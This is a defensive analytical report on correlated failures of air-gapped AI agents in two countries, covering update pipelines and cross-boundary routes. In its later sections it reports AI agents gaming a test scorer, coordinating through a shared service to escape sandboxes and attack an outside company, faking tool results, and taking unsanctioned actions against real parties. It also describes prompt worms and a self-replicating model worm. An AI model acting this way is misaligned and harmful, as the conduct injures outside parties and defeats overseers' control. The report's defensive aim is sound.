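The effective number of independent sites is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of sites and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two sites' failure records, with 1 for a year in which a site failed and 0 for a year in which it didn't. At ρ = 0.3, ten sites count as 10 ÷ 3.7, or about 2.7, independent sites. Adding more sites barely helps, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

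The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each record has variance σ², the average of N equally correlated records has variance (σ² ÷ N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), while the average of n independent records has variance σ² ÷ n. The effective number is the n that makes these variances equal. It therefore measures how much information ten sites provide about the failure rate. If ten governments pooled a year of records, their estimate would be about as precise as one from 2.7 independent sites.

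The effective number of sites does not give the chance that all ten fail together. Suppose there are two groups of ten sites, where each site has a 1% chance of failing each year. In the first group, a tenth of the failures come from a common cause that disables all ten sites. In the second, sites fail only in difficult years, which make up one year in ten, and each site then has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. The two groups have nearly the same correlation (0.10 and 0.09) and effective number (5.3 and 5.5). But all ten sites fail together about once in 1,000 years in the first group and once in 100 billion years in the second. This supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubt that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

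For two sites with rare failures, ρ and β are almost equal. For example, ρ is 0.099 when p = 0.01 and β = 0.1. An operator comparing only two countries can use either ρ or β.

### Choosing β with almost no records

A and B can't estimate β by waiting for joint failures. At 95% confidence, two years without one would only rule out a yearly chance above 78%. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a joint failure.

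Safety engineers have the same problem with rare failures and often use checklists to estimate β. Under the international standard IEC 61508, for example, an assessor scores electronic safety equipment on matters such as how well the units are separated, how much their designs differ and who maintains them, then converts the score into a value of β. Guidance for US nuclear plants lists similar features that components can share, including design, installation, maintenance and environment. The nuclear industry can check its figures against a database of recorded events. Nobody has such a database for national AI deployments, so a checklist score for them would look more precise than it is.

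The dependency list can still give a rough range. For each layer, B's operator estimates what share of A's failures would start there, and how likely it is that B would fail from the same fault within the same year. Multiplying the two gives that layer's contribution to β. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Where A's failure starts | Share of A's failures | Chance that B fails from the same fault that year | Contribution to β |
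|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol library and its updates (same) | 10% | 25–100% | 2.5–10% |
| Base weights and training data (related or unknown) | 50% | 5–50% | 2.5–25% |
| Inference engine and drivers (related) | 10% | 0–20% | 0–2% |
| Everything else (mostly unrelated) | 30% | 0–10% | 0–3% |
| Total | 100% | | 5–40% |

The 50% in the second row comes from the test results, in which B's model failed 30 of the 60 work orders that A's model failed. The lower figure of 5% allows for the possibility that B's crews rarely submit orders of that kind. The last row is above zero because unrelated components can still fail on the same difficult input. The final range is close to the one for hardware, but the similarity isn't meaningful because the figures are invented.

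Insurers face a larger version of this problem, called accumulation risk, in which one event causes claims under many policies at once. An accumulation model starts with a list of what each customer depends on. The modeller then supposes that one of those dependencies fails and adds up the losses. The modeller estimates the probability of the event last, so the model can be useful while that number is still a guess. Governments could do the same with their dependency lists by working out which agents in which countries would stop if a given library were faulty.

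*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that most such models for AI have yet to be built. According to the report, over 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. At that concentration, two deployments picked at random would have the same provider at least 21% of the time. This is not an estimate of β, because customers of one provider may use different models and most failures won't affect them all. The report also warns that agents are changing too fast for past losses to be a good guide, and the same problem applies to any β that A and B calculate from last year's models.

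For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a market for AI insurance, so the report's judgment that this risk is currently uninsurable is more credible. A government that runs its own agent can't exclude these losses and will have to bear them.

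An estimate can avoid relying on a single value of β, because the chance that both systems fail can't exceed the smaller of their individual chances, whatever they share. If each fails with probability 0.01 in a given year, they can't fail together more than once in a hundred years on average. If both countries can tolerate that, they don't need to know β. British regulators reasoned similarly about the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. As Littlewood and colleagues report, its target was to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but a later study showed that once in 1,000 would still be tolerable, and the nuclear inspectorate accepted the weaker figure.

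### The range for A and B

The chance of a joint failure also depends on p, which neither country knows well. The table gives the chance that both agents fail in the same year, assuming that they are equally reliable:

| Each agent's yearly chance of failure | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.40% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.70% | 2.1% |
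| 20% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 9.4% |

β matters most when failures are rare. In the top row, raising β from 0.05 to 0.4 makes a joint failure about seven times as likely. In the bottom row, the same change only doubles the probability, because agents that fail one year in five will often fail together by chance. If A and B have agents that unreliable, they would do better to fix their own agents before addressing what they share.

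A has already failed, so B's operator is more interested in the chance that B will fail too. Dividing the top row by 1% puts that chance between 6% and 40%, compared with 1% if the two were independent. Investigating A's failure could change this estimate substantially. If A's engineers trace the unsafe approvals to a mistake in A's own settings, B's risk falls most of the way back to 1%.

The table counts any two failures in the same year as a joint failure, so there may still be time for a warning between them. If a flaw in the base weights appeared in A in March and in B in November, B would have eight months to act.

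Most of the uncertainty in β comes from the row for weights and training data, which contributes between 2.5 and 25 percentage points. B's operator could narrow this range by counting how often B's crews submit the kinds of order that both models failed. It could also recalculate the row for the replacement model from another developer, which failed 12 of the 60 orders that A's model failed. That would lower the row's maximum from 25 to 10 percentage points and the upper limit for β from 0.4 to 0.25. With a 1% failure rate, the worst case would then be one joint failure in about 390 years, compared with one in 250 years for the current model.

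## Controlling what updates bring into isolated sites

A and B run the same version of the protocol library, so one bad patch on their monthly disks could put a new fault into both agents in the same week. But the operators have more control over updates than over their models' ancestry, because they decide which files to install and when.

### From the supplier to the running system

TrendAI's *Securing Sovereign AI*, a guide from a security company, describes physical media as the main route for updates into an air-gapped site. It advises suppliers to sign every model, package and configuration file, and sites to refuse any file without a valid signature. This is advice from a company that sells security products, so it doesn't show how many governments work this way. Combined with ordinary software practice, it gives seven steps:

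| Step | Faults it can catch | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Build: the supplier assembles weights, software and rule files into a package | Code that won't run; components with published security flaws | Code that runs but gives wrong results; malware that nobody has reported yet |
| Sign: the supplier adds a cryptographic signature | None yet, but the site can later detect a changed or substituted file | Every fault already in the package |
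| Transfer: staff copy the package to a disk or send it through a one-way link | Damaged copies, if the site compares hashes | Everything in an intact package |
| Scan: the site checks the package for malware | Known malware | New malware; harmful instructions in ordinary text; weights with a hidden behaviour |
| Test: the site runs the update on a separate copy of its system | Failures that the test cases provoke | Rare triggers, future dates, behaviour that nobody measures |
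| Activate: the site switches to the new version | Missing or invalid signatures; crashes at start-up | Faults that wait for a trigger |
| Report back: the site tells the supplier how the update performed | Faults seen at one site, before other sites install them | Faults nobody noticed; reports that arrive too late |

To sign a package, the supplier computes its hash and combines the hash with a secret key. The site uses a matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact package. A valid signature proves where the package came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It doesn't prove that the package works, because the supplier may have made a mistake before signing it. Similarly, if A and B found that the hashes of their copies of the library matched, they would know that nobody had altered only one country's copy, but not that the library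 works.

Scanning protects AI systems less well than it protects ordinary software. Offices often clean incoming documents by removing macros (small programs inside a document) and embedded files. TrendAI points out that this doesn't help against text written to mislead a model, because the text itself is harmful.

The test is the site's best chance to see how the update handles local work orders before relying on it, but operators may have little time for testing. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and limited testing windows among the constraints on critical infrastructure.

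A supplier learns about faults more slowly from an isolated site than from connected software, where it can often see crashes within minutes. An isolated site can't send its logs outside, so someone there has to notice the fault and report it to the supplier.

### A package from the wrong source

Signature checks are most useful when someone other than the supplier has made the update. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same format. Both versions contained malware that stole passwords and access keys. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public site that distributes Python packages, says users downloaded them more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about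 40 minutes. PyPI's time is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the servers.

LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the developers ran while building new versions. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to an attack on Trivy five days earlier. A scanner needs access to the files it checks, so it is also a possible point of failure. If A's and B's suppliers use the same scanner, it belongs on both dependency lists.

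The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal build process and uploaded their files directly to PyPI. PyPI recommends a publishing method that lets users see when a release didn't come through a project's usual process, and LiteLLM has since adopted it. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, escaped the attack because it specified the exact version of each component. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations requested no particular version and so received the newest.

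An operator may not know that it uses LiteLLM, because agent frameworks can install it automatically as a component. An air gap would have stopped the malware from sending stolen passwords out over the network, but not from doing damage inside the site. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the malware to PyPI, warned that it could spread to Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers managed together).

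The contractor's internet-connected build machine is at greater risk than the isolated site. If malware stole the contractor's signing key there, the attackers could make malicious updates with valid signatures. TrendAI recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. But malware that controls the build machine might still be able to send the device a malicious file to sign.

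### A file type that skipped staged release

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software, and the computers crashed. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Checking the file's origin would not have prevented the crashes, because the file did come from CrowdStrike.

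CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of this kind of file, which listed 21 input values, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20. The company's tests and earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never needed to read it. A rule in the July file required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because the checker's rules also specified 21 values.

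CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these precautions didn't cover files of this type, which the company describes as configuration data, not code. A customer who stayed behind on the main software could still receive the faulty file immediately. After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages too, waiting at each stage to collect data, and let customers choose when and where to install them.

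An AI agent has similar files, such as its standing instructions, tool descriptions and filter rules. Changing one line of the instructions can alter the agent's decisions as much as new weights can. If A's contractor tests weights for a month but sends out new filter rules untested, it leaves the same gap that CrowdStrike did. The release rules should therefore cover every file that can change what the agent does.

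### A change in behaviour that the tests missed

A model update can also make an agent worse without crashing anything. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

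The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company chose to trust the good results over the testers' impressions. The release began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about a day later.

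Testing the update on a small group first didn't help, because OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Similarly, a power grid's field crews would probably welcome an agent that approved more of their requests, so a trial that measured crew satisfaction or completed jobs could make an overly lenient agent look like an improvement.

Testers can catch this by giving the old and new versions the same invented work orders and counting how many unsafe ones each approves. They should also read every order that got different decisions from the two versions, since a small change in the total can hide new failures. If an experienced dispatcher still thinks the new version is too lenient, the GPT-4o case is a good reason to delay the update and investigate further.

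Feedback from ordinary users helped OpenAI notice the problem within days. An isolated agent has far fewer users, and its supplier may not hear from any of them.

### A fault that was already installed

Sometimes systems fail without any new update to catch. On 6 December 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed because of software from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. The company's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) named an expired certificate in two versions of the software as the main cause. A certificate links a cryptographic key to its owner and is valid only until a set date.

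Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the British regulator's decision, says that the certificate in O2's software expired at 4:30 a.m. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that the Japanese operator detected the failure at 1:39 p.m. local time, which was 4:39 a.m. in Britain. SoftBank had switching machines in both Tokyo and Osaka, but they all failed because they ran the same software, which had been in service for nine months. Ericsson told SoftBank that the same fault had struck other operators in 11 countries at the same time.

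Independent measurements support part of this account. OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) analysed data from hundreds of networks and found sudden drops in 4G availability at O2, SoftBank and Vietnam's Mobifone. Failures elsewhere may have been too small or too short to show up in the data. The Australian operator Telstra was also an Ericsson customer but said the fault had not affected it, according to iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*. It may have been running a different version of the software.

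This precedent is the closest to the case of A and B, because a common cause made operators in different countries fail within minutes of each other. An air gap would not have prevented the failures, because isolated computers also have clocks.

O2's outage lasted almost 23 hours, and finding a fix took about 12 of them. Ofcom considered O2's procedures for testing new software robust, but they weren't designed to find this kind of error, and nobody had told O2 about the certificate. Ofcom now expects operators to get specific assurances from their suppliers about certificate management.

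A and B can ask their suppliers for a list of every date on which something stops working, including when certificates and licences expire. They can also run a copy of the system with its clock set a year ahead. This test on SoftBank's software nine months earlier would have gone past the expiry date. To test the model itself, testers should also change the dates in prompts and work orders, because a language model usually gets the date from them. TrendAI warns that a poisoned model can be triggered by a date and behave normally for months or years before then.

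Signature checks can cause the same problem. Suppose one supplier signs the models for 20 sites, and each site checks the signature whenever it loads its model. If the sites also reject expired certificates, all 20 could be unable to restart their agents on the same morning.

### A release to 20 sites in three waves

Staged rollout means sending an update to a few sites first and to the rest later. Suppose a supplier has 20 isolated sites and sends an update to one site on day 0, four more on day 7 and the other 15 on day 14. The update has a fault that shows on the third day after installation, so the first site fails on day 3. The number of sites that install the fault then depends on how long the first site's report takes to get out:

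| Delay before the report reaches the supplier | Day the supplier finds out | Sites with the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Day 5 | 1 |
| 10 days | Day 13 | 5 |
| 12 days | Day 15 | 20 |

The four sites in the second wave fail on day 10, but their reports don't help if they are just as slow. Two extra days of delay at a single site therefore raise the number of faulty sites from 5 to 20.

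To stop the release before the next wave, the supplier needs

days until the fault shows + days until the report arrives < days between waves

With a 12-day delay, the waves would have to be more than 15 days apart to limit the fault to one site. At 16 days apart, the last 15 sites would get every good update on day 32. Getting the report out in three days would protect just as many sites and leave the waves a week apart. A phone call giving the version number and a brief description of the failure, without log files, would be enough to pause the release. The pause also has to reach sites that already have the disk but haven't installed the update.

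The example is optimistic because the fault shows up on schedule. If each site instead has a 10% chance per week of meeting the trigger, the odds of catching the fault are worse. By day 14, the first site has run the update for two weeks and four others have run it for one, which makes six site-weeks. The chance that at least one site has failed by then is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Even with instant reporting, the faulty update would reach all 20 sites more than half the time. The supplier can improve the odds by starting with busy sites that handle varied work, or by including more sites in the first wave. Neither measure would have caught the Ericsson fault, which had no visible effect for nine months.

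If A always installs the library's patches two weeks before B, A takes the risk of each new patch, and B gets a warning only if A reports its failures. The two countries could take turns installing first, or they could begin by running each patch on a copy of the agent that receives real requests but has no authority to approve work. They could then spot bad decisions without putting a crew at risk.

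### Waiting or patching

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly somebody discovers the fault. The next table treats the four incidents as if each had involved a file that staff copied to a disk once a month, at a random time, always taking the newest version.

| Faulty version | Time before withdrawal or failure | Chance that a given month's disk would include it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's configuration file | 78 minutes | 0.2% |
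| LiteLLM's compromised versions | 2 hours 32 minutes | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o update | About 5 days | 17% |
| Ericsson's software at SoftBank | 9 months | 100% |

A site updated by monthly disk would probably have avoided the CrowdStrike and LiteLLM faults by luck. An operator can get the same protection more reliably by waiting before installing each update. PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", settings that block packages released within, for example, the last three days. This gives security researchers time to find malware. But if a fault appears only in use, somebody has to use the update first. If all 20 sites wait three days and then install it together, no operator can learn from a failure at another site before installing.

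Waiting is dangerous when an update fixes a publicly known security flaw, because attackers may learn how to exploit it by comparing the old and new software. In the example with 20 sites, releasing a patch in weekly waves leaves 4 sites unpatched for 7 days and 15 sites for 14 days, a total of 238 site-days. Waves 16 days apart would raise this to 544.

AI may be making these delays more dangerous. According to Trout and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human direction. An attacker with a similar model might need much less time to turn a published flaw into an attack.

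PyPI advises against delaying security fixes, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt them from cooldowns by default. The exemption makes sense, but security updates can be faulty too. CrowdStrike's faulty July 2024 update used a file type the company had designed for rapid delivery, so that customers would be protected quickly against new threats.

A rough calculation can help an operator decide whether to delay a patch. Suppose that 2% of patches contain a serious fault, and a two-week wait would reveal three-quarters of those faults. Waiting then avoids a 1.5% chance of installing a bad patch. If a successful attack would do as much harm as a bad patch, patching immediately is safer when the daily chance of such an attack exceeds 1.5% ÷ 14, or about 0.11%. These figures are invented, but the answer differs between sites because their risk of attack differs. A server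 on the public internet could easily face a higher daily risk than that, while an air-gapped agent may face a lower one if the attacker needs a network connection.

The air gap offers less protection if a file can exploit the flaw. For example, if the flaw is in the software that opens suppliers' forms, an attack could arrive on the disk that brings the monthly documents. The operator could stop loading outside documents while it tests the patch, which would reduce the risk without rushing the installation. If the agent can't work without those documents, a shorter rollout is better. The site could test the patch on a copy overnight, and the supplier could release it to one site the next day and to the others a day or two later.

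Running an older version of software can prevent or end an outage. CrowdStrike's faulty file didn't affect computers with versions of its main software older than 7.11, and SoftBank restored its service in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version of Ericsson's software. But a site that stays on an old version keeps every flaw that the supplier has fixed in later versions. If several governments bought the same disconnected product in the same year and rarely updated it, they would all have the same flaws, and attackers could learn about them from the supplier's security notices.

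The chip driver on A and B's dependency list is a small example of this. B's version is a year older than A's, so B is safe from any fault introduced in the past year but still has the flaws the maker fixed in that time. Updating would give B the same driver as A, including any new fault. B can reduce that risk by installing A's current version one disk later than A did and asking A how it performed.

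## Finding the routes by which agents and content cross the boundary

Testing and staging updates covers only the files that a supplier officially sends to a site. Other material gets in through ordinary work. A technician plugs in a laptop, an engineer copies a script from a colleague abroad, or a neighbouring grid company sends its plan for a shared power line. Any of these can carry a fault from one deployment to another, and they are unlikely to appear on a network diagram.

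### How to search for routes

The operator can start with the agent and trace its inputs backwards. For every document, database, tool and memory file the agent reads, the operator asks who wrote it and from what sources, then asks the same about those sources until the trail ends inside the site or leaves it. The operator then follows the agent's outputs to find out who receives them and whether another model reads them.

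The list of routes should include read-only connections, because a language model may act differently because of what it reads. Security reviews often concentrate instead on what a program can change. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, a 2026 paper on self-spreading attacks, reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems built on language models.

| Route | What can cross | Where to look |
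|---|---|---|
| Shared documents and code repositories | Instructions hidden in text, wrong data, copied code | Origin of each file in the agent's search index; outside contributors to each repository |
| Synthetic training data | Mistakes in the content, and hidden traits if the two models have the same base | Name and base of the model that wrote the data; the data supplier's other customers |
| Reused credentials (passwords and access keys) | An agent or intruder with somebody else's permissions | Configuration files, scripts and public code; any key that works at two sites |
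| Maintenance laptops and disks | Malware, unlisted files, logs from the last site visited | Visitor records; each device's serial number and previous sites |
| Internal services that several agents can reach | Messages, files and goals that one agent leaves and another picks up | Package stores, shared drives, caches and logs to which more than one agent can write |
| People who carry outputs across | Reports, pasted answers, settings, informal fixes | Interviews; joint projects; staff who work for both sides |

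According to an opinion article in The New Indian Express, India's cyber-incident agency, CERT-In, said that AI agents had got into the live systems of Indian organisations while the agents' developers were testing them. The agents used the same exposed credentials in separate operations, and none of the organisations seems to have noticed. A login with a valid password looks normal in a log. A reused credential also doesn't prove that anything passed between the agents, because each could have found the exposed password separately.

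A tracer can reveal some of the habits that nobody writes down. A's operator could invent an office printer, give it a serial number that exists nowhere else and mention it in one document on a shared project drive. If the number later turns up in B's search index or training data, there is a route from A to B, and the date the number appeared helps to identify that route. If it never turns up, that document didn't reach the places B searched, but another might have.

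### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI didn't intend them to communicate with one another or reach the internet. But they all installed software packages from the same internal service, which had internet access to download them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents turned this service into a message board and used it to reach the internet.

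METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

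OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents passed on goals as well as information. One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

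According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, an internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of this activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Content therefore passed between agents running on different models, though both came from the same company.

OpenAI had already removed the message board once, without meaning to. Agents had first left messages on the service in May, during training, and one team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, but OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July. An operator who finds suspicious content at a site therefore has to close the route it came by, because deleted content may return within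 days.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI for the independent investigation. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had faked the results of some tool calls, although the fakes the investigators saw were small trials. A site that may need to reconstruct an incident should keep a copy of its logs where its agents can't write.

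### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes a similar problem in the same month. The institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

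In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. A more important finding for this kind of search is that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, even though the runs were separate, because every agent could reach the same public website.

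The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. No agent broke out of its sandbox. The rate of 10 in 122 therefore can't be applied to agents in ordinary use, let alone to agents behind an air gap.

### A sandbox is different from an air gap

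A sandbox relies on software to restrict what an agent can do on a machine that is still connected to others. If someone forgets a rule, or the software that enforces it has a flaw, the agent may immediately reach other systems. A physical air gap leaves no connection for an agent to find, however capable it is.

The air gap makes coordination much harder. OpenAI's agents made progress by trying something, posting the result and getting a reply, often within hours. If A and B exchanged one disk a month in each direction, a question and its answer could take two months. But one disk can hold far more than 70,000 messages, so the air gap gives less protection against a single document that harms an agent as soon as it is read.

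The air gap also doesn't separate agents on the same side of it. If B's grid operator ran a second agent for purchasing and both agents used the same package store, they could pass messages through it, much as OpenAI's agents did. B's operator should give each agent its own store, or at least make the shared one read-only for agents.

Operators also need to check the air gap itself. The New Indian Express reports that after the Hugging Face incident, a United Nations scientific panel advised operators to verify isolation instead of assuming it. At B's site, somebody would have to trace the cables, look for forgotten modems and wireless cards, and ask what the last visiting technician plugged in.

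### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm (malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine) discovered in 2010, shows that a program can cross an air gap and then turn up in other countries. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on removable drives, which is probably how it got in. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, nearly 60% of them in Iran and most of the rest in Indonesia and India.

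Stuxnet sabotaged only particular industrial equipment set up in a particular way. Elsewhere it did little except spread. So B's operator can't conclude from B's good record that nothing has crossed from A, because the content may act only under conditions that exist in A.

Each copy of Stuxnet contained a record of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. An ordinary document contains no such record, but B's staff can make their own by logging the source, date and hash of every file they load.

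### Text that makes an agent pass it on

Text can also spread between systems if it makes agents copy it into what they write next. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an early example, Morris II, in which text in an email made AI assistants leak data and forward the text to other assistants. Such text can apparently arise without an outside attacker. OpenAI has reported that self-copying instructions emerged while it was training its models against attacks, though it saw no effects outside simulated tools.

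*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to the situation of A and B. Its simulated assistants had private memories and no way to contact one another, but their users exchanged reports and other files. The researchers put harmful text into one file and tracked its spread. An assistant that read an affected file adopted the planted goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In simulations with 30 assistants, each assistant affected early on passed the text to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and the text eventually reached 60% to 100% of the group.

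Those rates would probably be lower at air-gapped sites. In the main experiments, the assistants contacted an outside server that restored the text to its original form. Without the server, the text degraded from one copy to the next. Every assistant in a simulation ran the same model, and the researchers had tuned the text to that model. The tuning took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Grok 4.6, they stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, the text was getting past the first assistant in about a fifth of runs.

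A few files and assistants caused most of the spread. About half of the affected assistants did not pass the text on, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One file was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory was therefore not enough, because the assistant could pick up the text again from the next affected file. Governments searching their own sites should probably start with the documents that the most sites load, such as a regional safety standard or a standard form.

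### When content keeps spreading

A simple formula gives the average number of further deployments to which each affected deployment passes the content:

R = systems contacted × chance of acceptance × share susceptible

"Systems contacted" is the number of other deployments that receive the text from an affected deployment before somebody cleans up that deployment. "Share susceptible" is the fraction of those whose models the text can influence at all. "Chance of acceptance" is how often a susceptible deployment takes in the text and then reproduces it.

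Suppose an affected deployment contacts four others, the chance of acceptance is 0.5, and 60% are susceptible. Then R = 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2, and each round of spread is on average larger than the one before. Halving the susceptible share to 30% gives R = 0.6, and the spread dies out.

R is the average number of other deployments that each affected deployment goes on to affect. When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts in one deployment dies out after affecting 1 ÷ (1 − R) deployments on average, or 2.5 when R is 0.6. An R of 1.2 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. If each affected deployment contacts exactly four others, and each of these has an independent 30% chance of picking up the content and passing it on, about 60% of outbreaks would die out by chance.

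An air gap reduces the number of contacts per month, but it may also delay the clean-up. Suppose an affected deployment sends documents to one new partner each month, with the same acceptance and susceptibility as before. If its operator finds the content after two months, R is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, but if the operator takes six months, R is 1.8.

*AgentWorm* (2026) shows how much R depends on clean-up in a more connected setting. Its model gives every agent five contacts per cycle and assumes that operators clean up 5% of affected agents each cycle, which gives an R between 21 and 32. By the same formula, R would still be about 1.6 to 2.4 if operators cleaned up half of the affected agents each cycle. These figures assume that all agents have the same number of contacts, which is unlikely between governments. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that an infection can persist in networks where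 a few members have very many contacts, even if it rarely passes between members. A contractor that carries disks to 20 sites would be such a member, so its laptops deserve more attention than any single site's.

The models' ancestry affects R by changing the share of agents that are susceptible. Attacks on a base model often carry over to its derivatives, so text that influences A's agent is more likely to influence B's if their models share a base. A weakness in that base can therefore also help harmful text spread from one country to the other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* doesn't settle how much a mixture of models would slow the spread, because none of its simulations included more than one model.

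The AI market as a whole gives a rough idea of the susceptible share. Trout and colleagues' figure for the three biggest providers implies that the largest has more than a quarter of deployments. If a text worked on all of that provider's models, more than a quarter of randomly chosen contacts would be susceptible to it. With four contacts and a 0.5 chance of acceptance, R would be at least 0.5. But governments don't exchange documents at random, and the susceptible share among neighbours that have adopted the same regional model could easily be 60% or more.

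### Worms that bring their own model

Using different models may help less against a worm that adapts to each target. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe a laboratory worm that uses language models to plan a separate attack on each machine it reaches. It runs open models on the machines it has taken over, so the target doesn't need its own AI. Operators can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the flaws it relies on, but one that looks for new flaws on each machine is harder to stop.

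On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on a worm that would carry a model's weights from device to device. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers set up a closed network of eight simulated Android devices with no password protection. The open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. None of the other open models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The experiments show that a large model can spread a small one across unprotected devices, but not yet that a small model can spread itself. Anthropic estimates that small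 models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. An outside academic pointed out that nobody has independently verified the work, according to The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

At an air-gapped site, a worm of this kind would have to arrive on a disk or a laptop like any other program. GLM-5.2 is more than a terabyte, which staff would probably notice. A small model can fit in a few gigabytes and might not stand out on a disk that normally carries weights. The signature checks used for updates should catch it if staff apply them to every file on the disk.

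### Searching the routes between A and B

B's operator can first ask A for a list of hashes for everything A's agent read while handling the three unsafe work orders. B's staff then compare the hashes with their own log of loaded files, and might find that two files match.

One document is an equipment notice that a supplier sent to both countries. It didn't pass from one country to the other, but it could still confuse both agents. The other is a plan for the cross-border power line. B's engineers wrote it, and A's engineers added a summary by A's agent and sent it back. B's staff loaded that version nine days before A's agent cleared the first unsafe order.

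This is a real route between the two agents. B's operator removes the plan from the agent's search index and keeps a copy for the investigators. The staff also check every document that B's agent has written since it gained access to the plan, because the agent may have copied part of the summary into its own reports or memory. They have to trace any document that contains copied text too.

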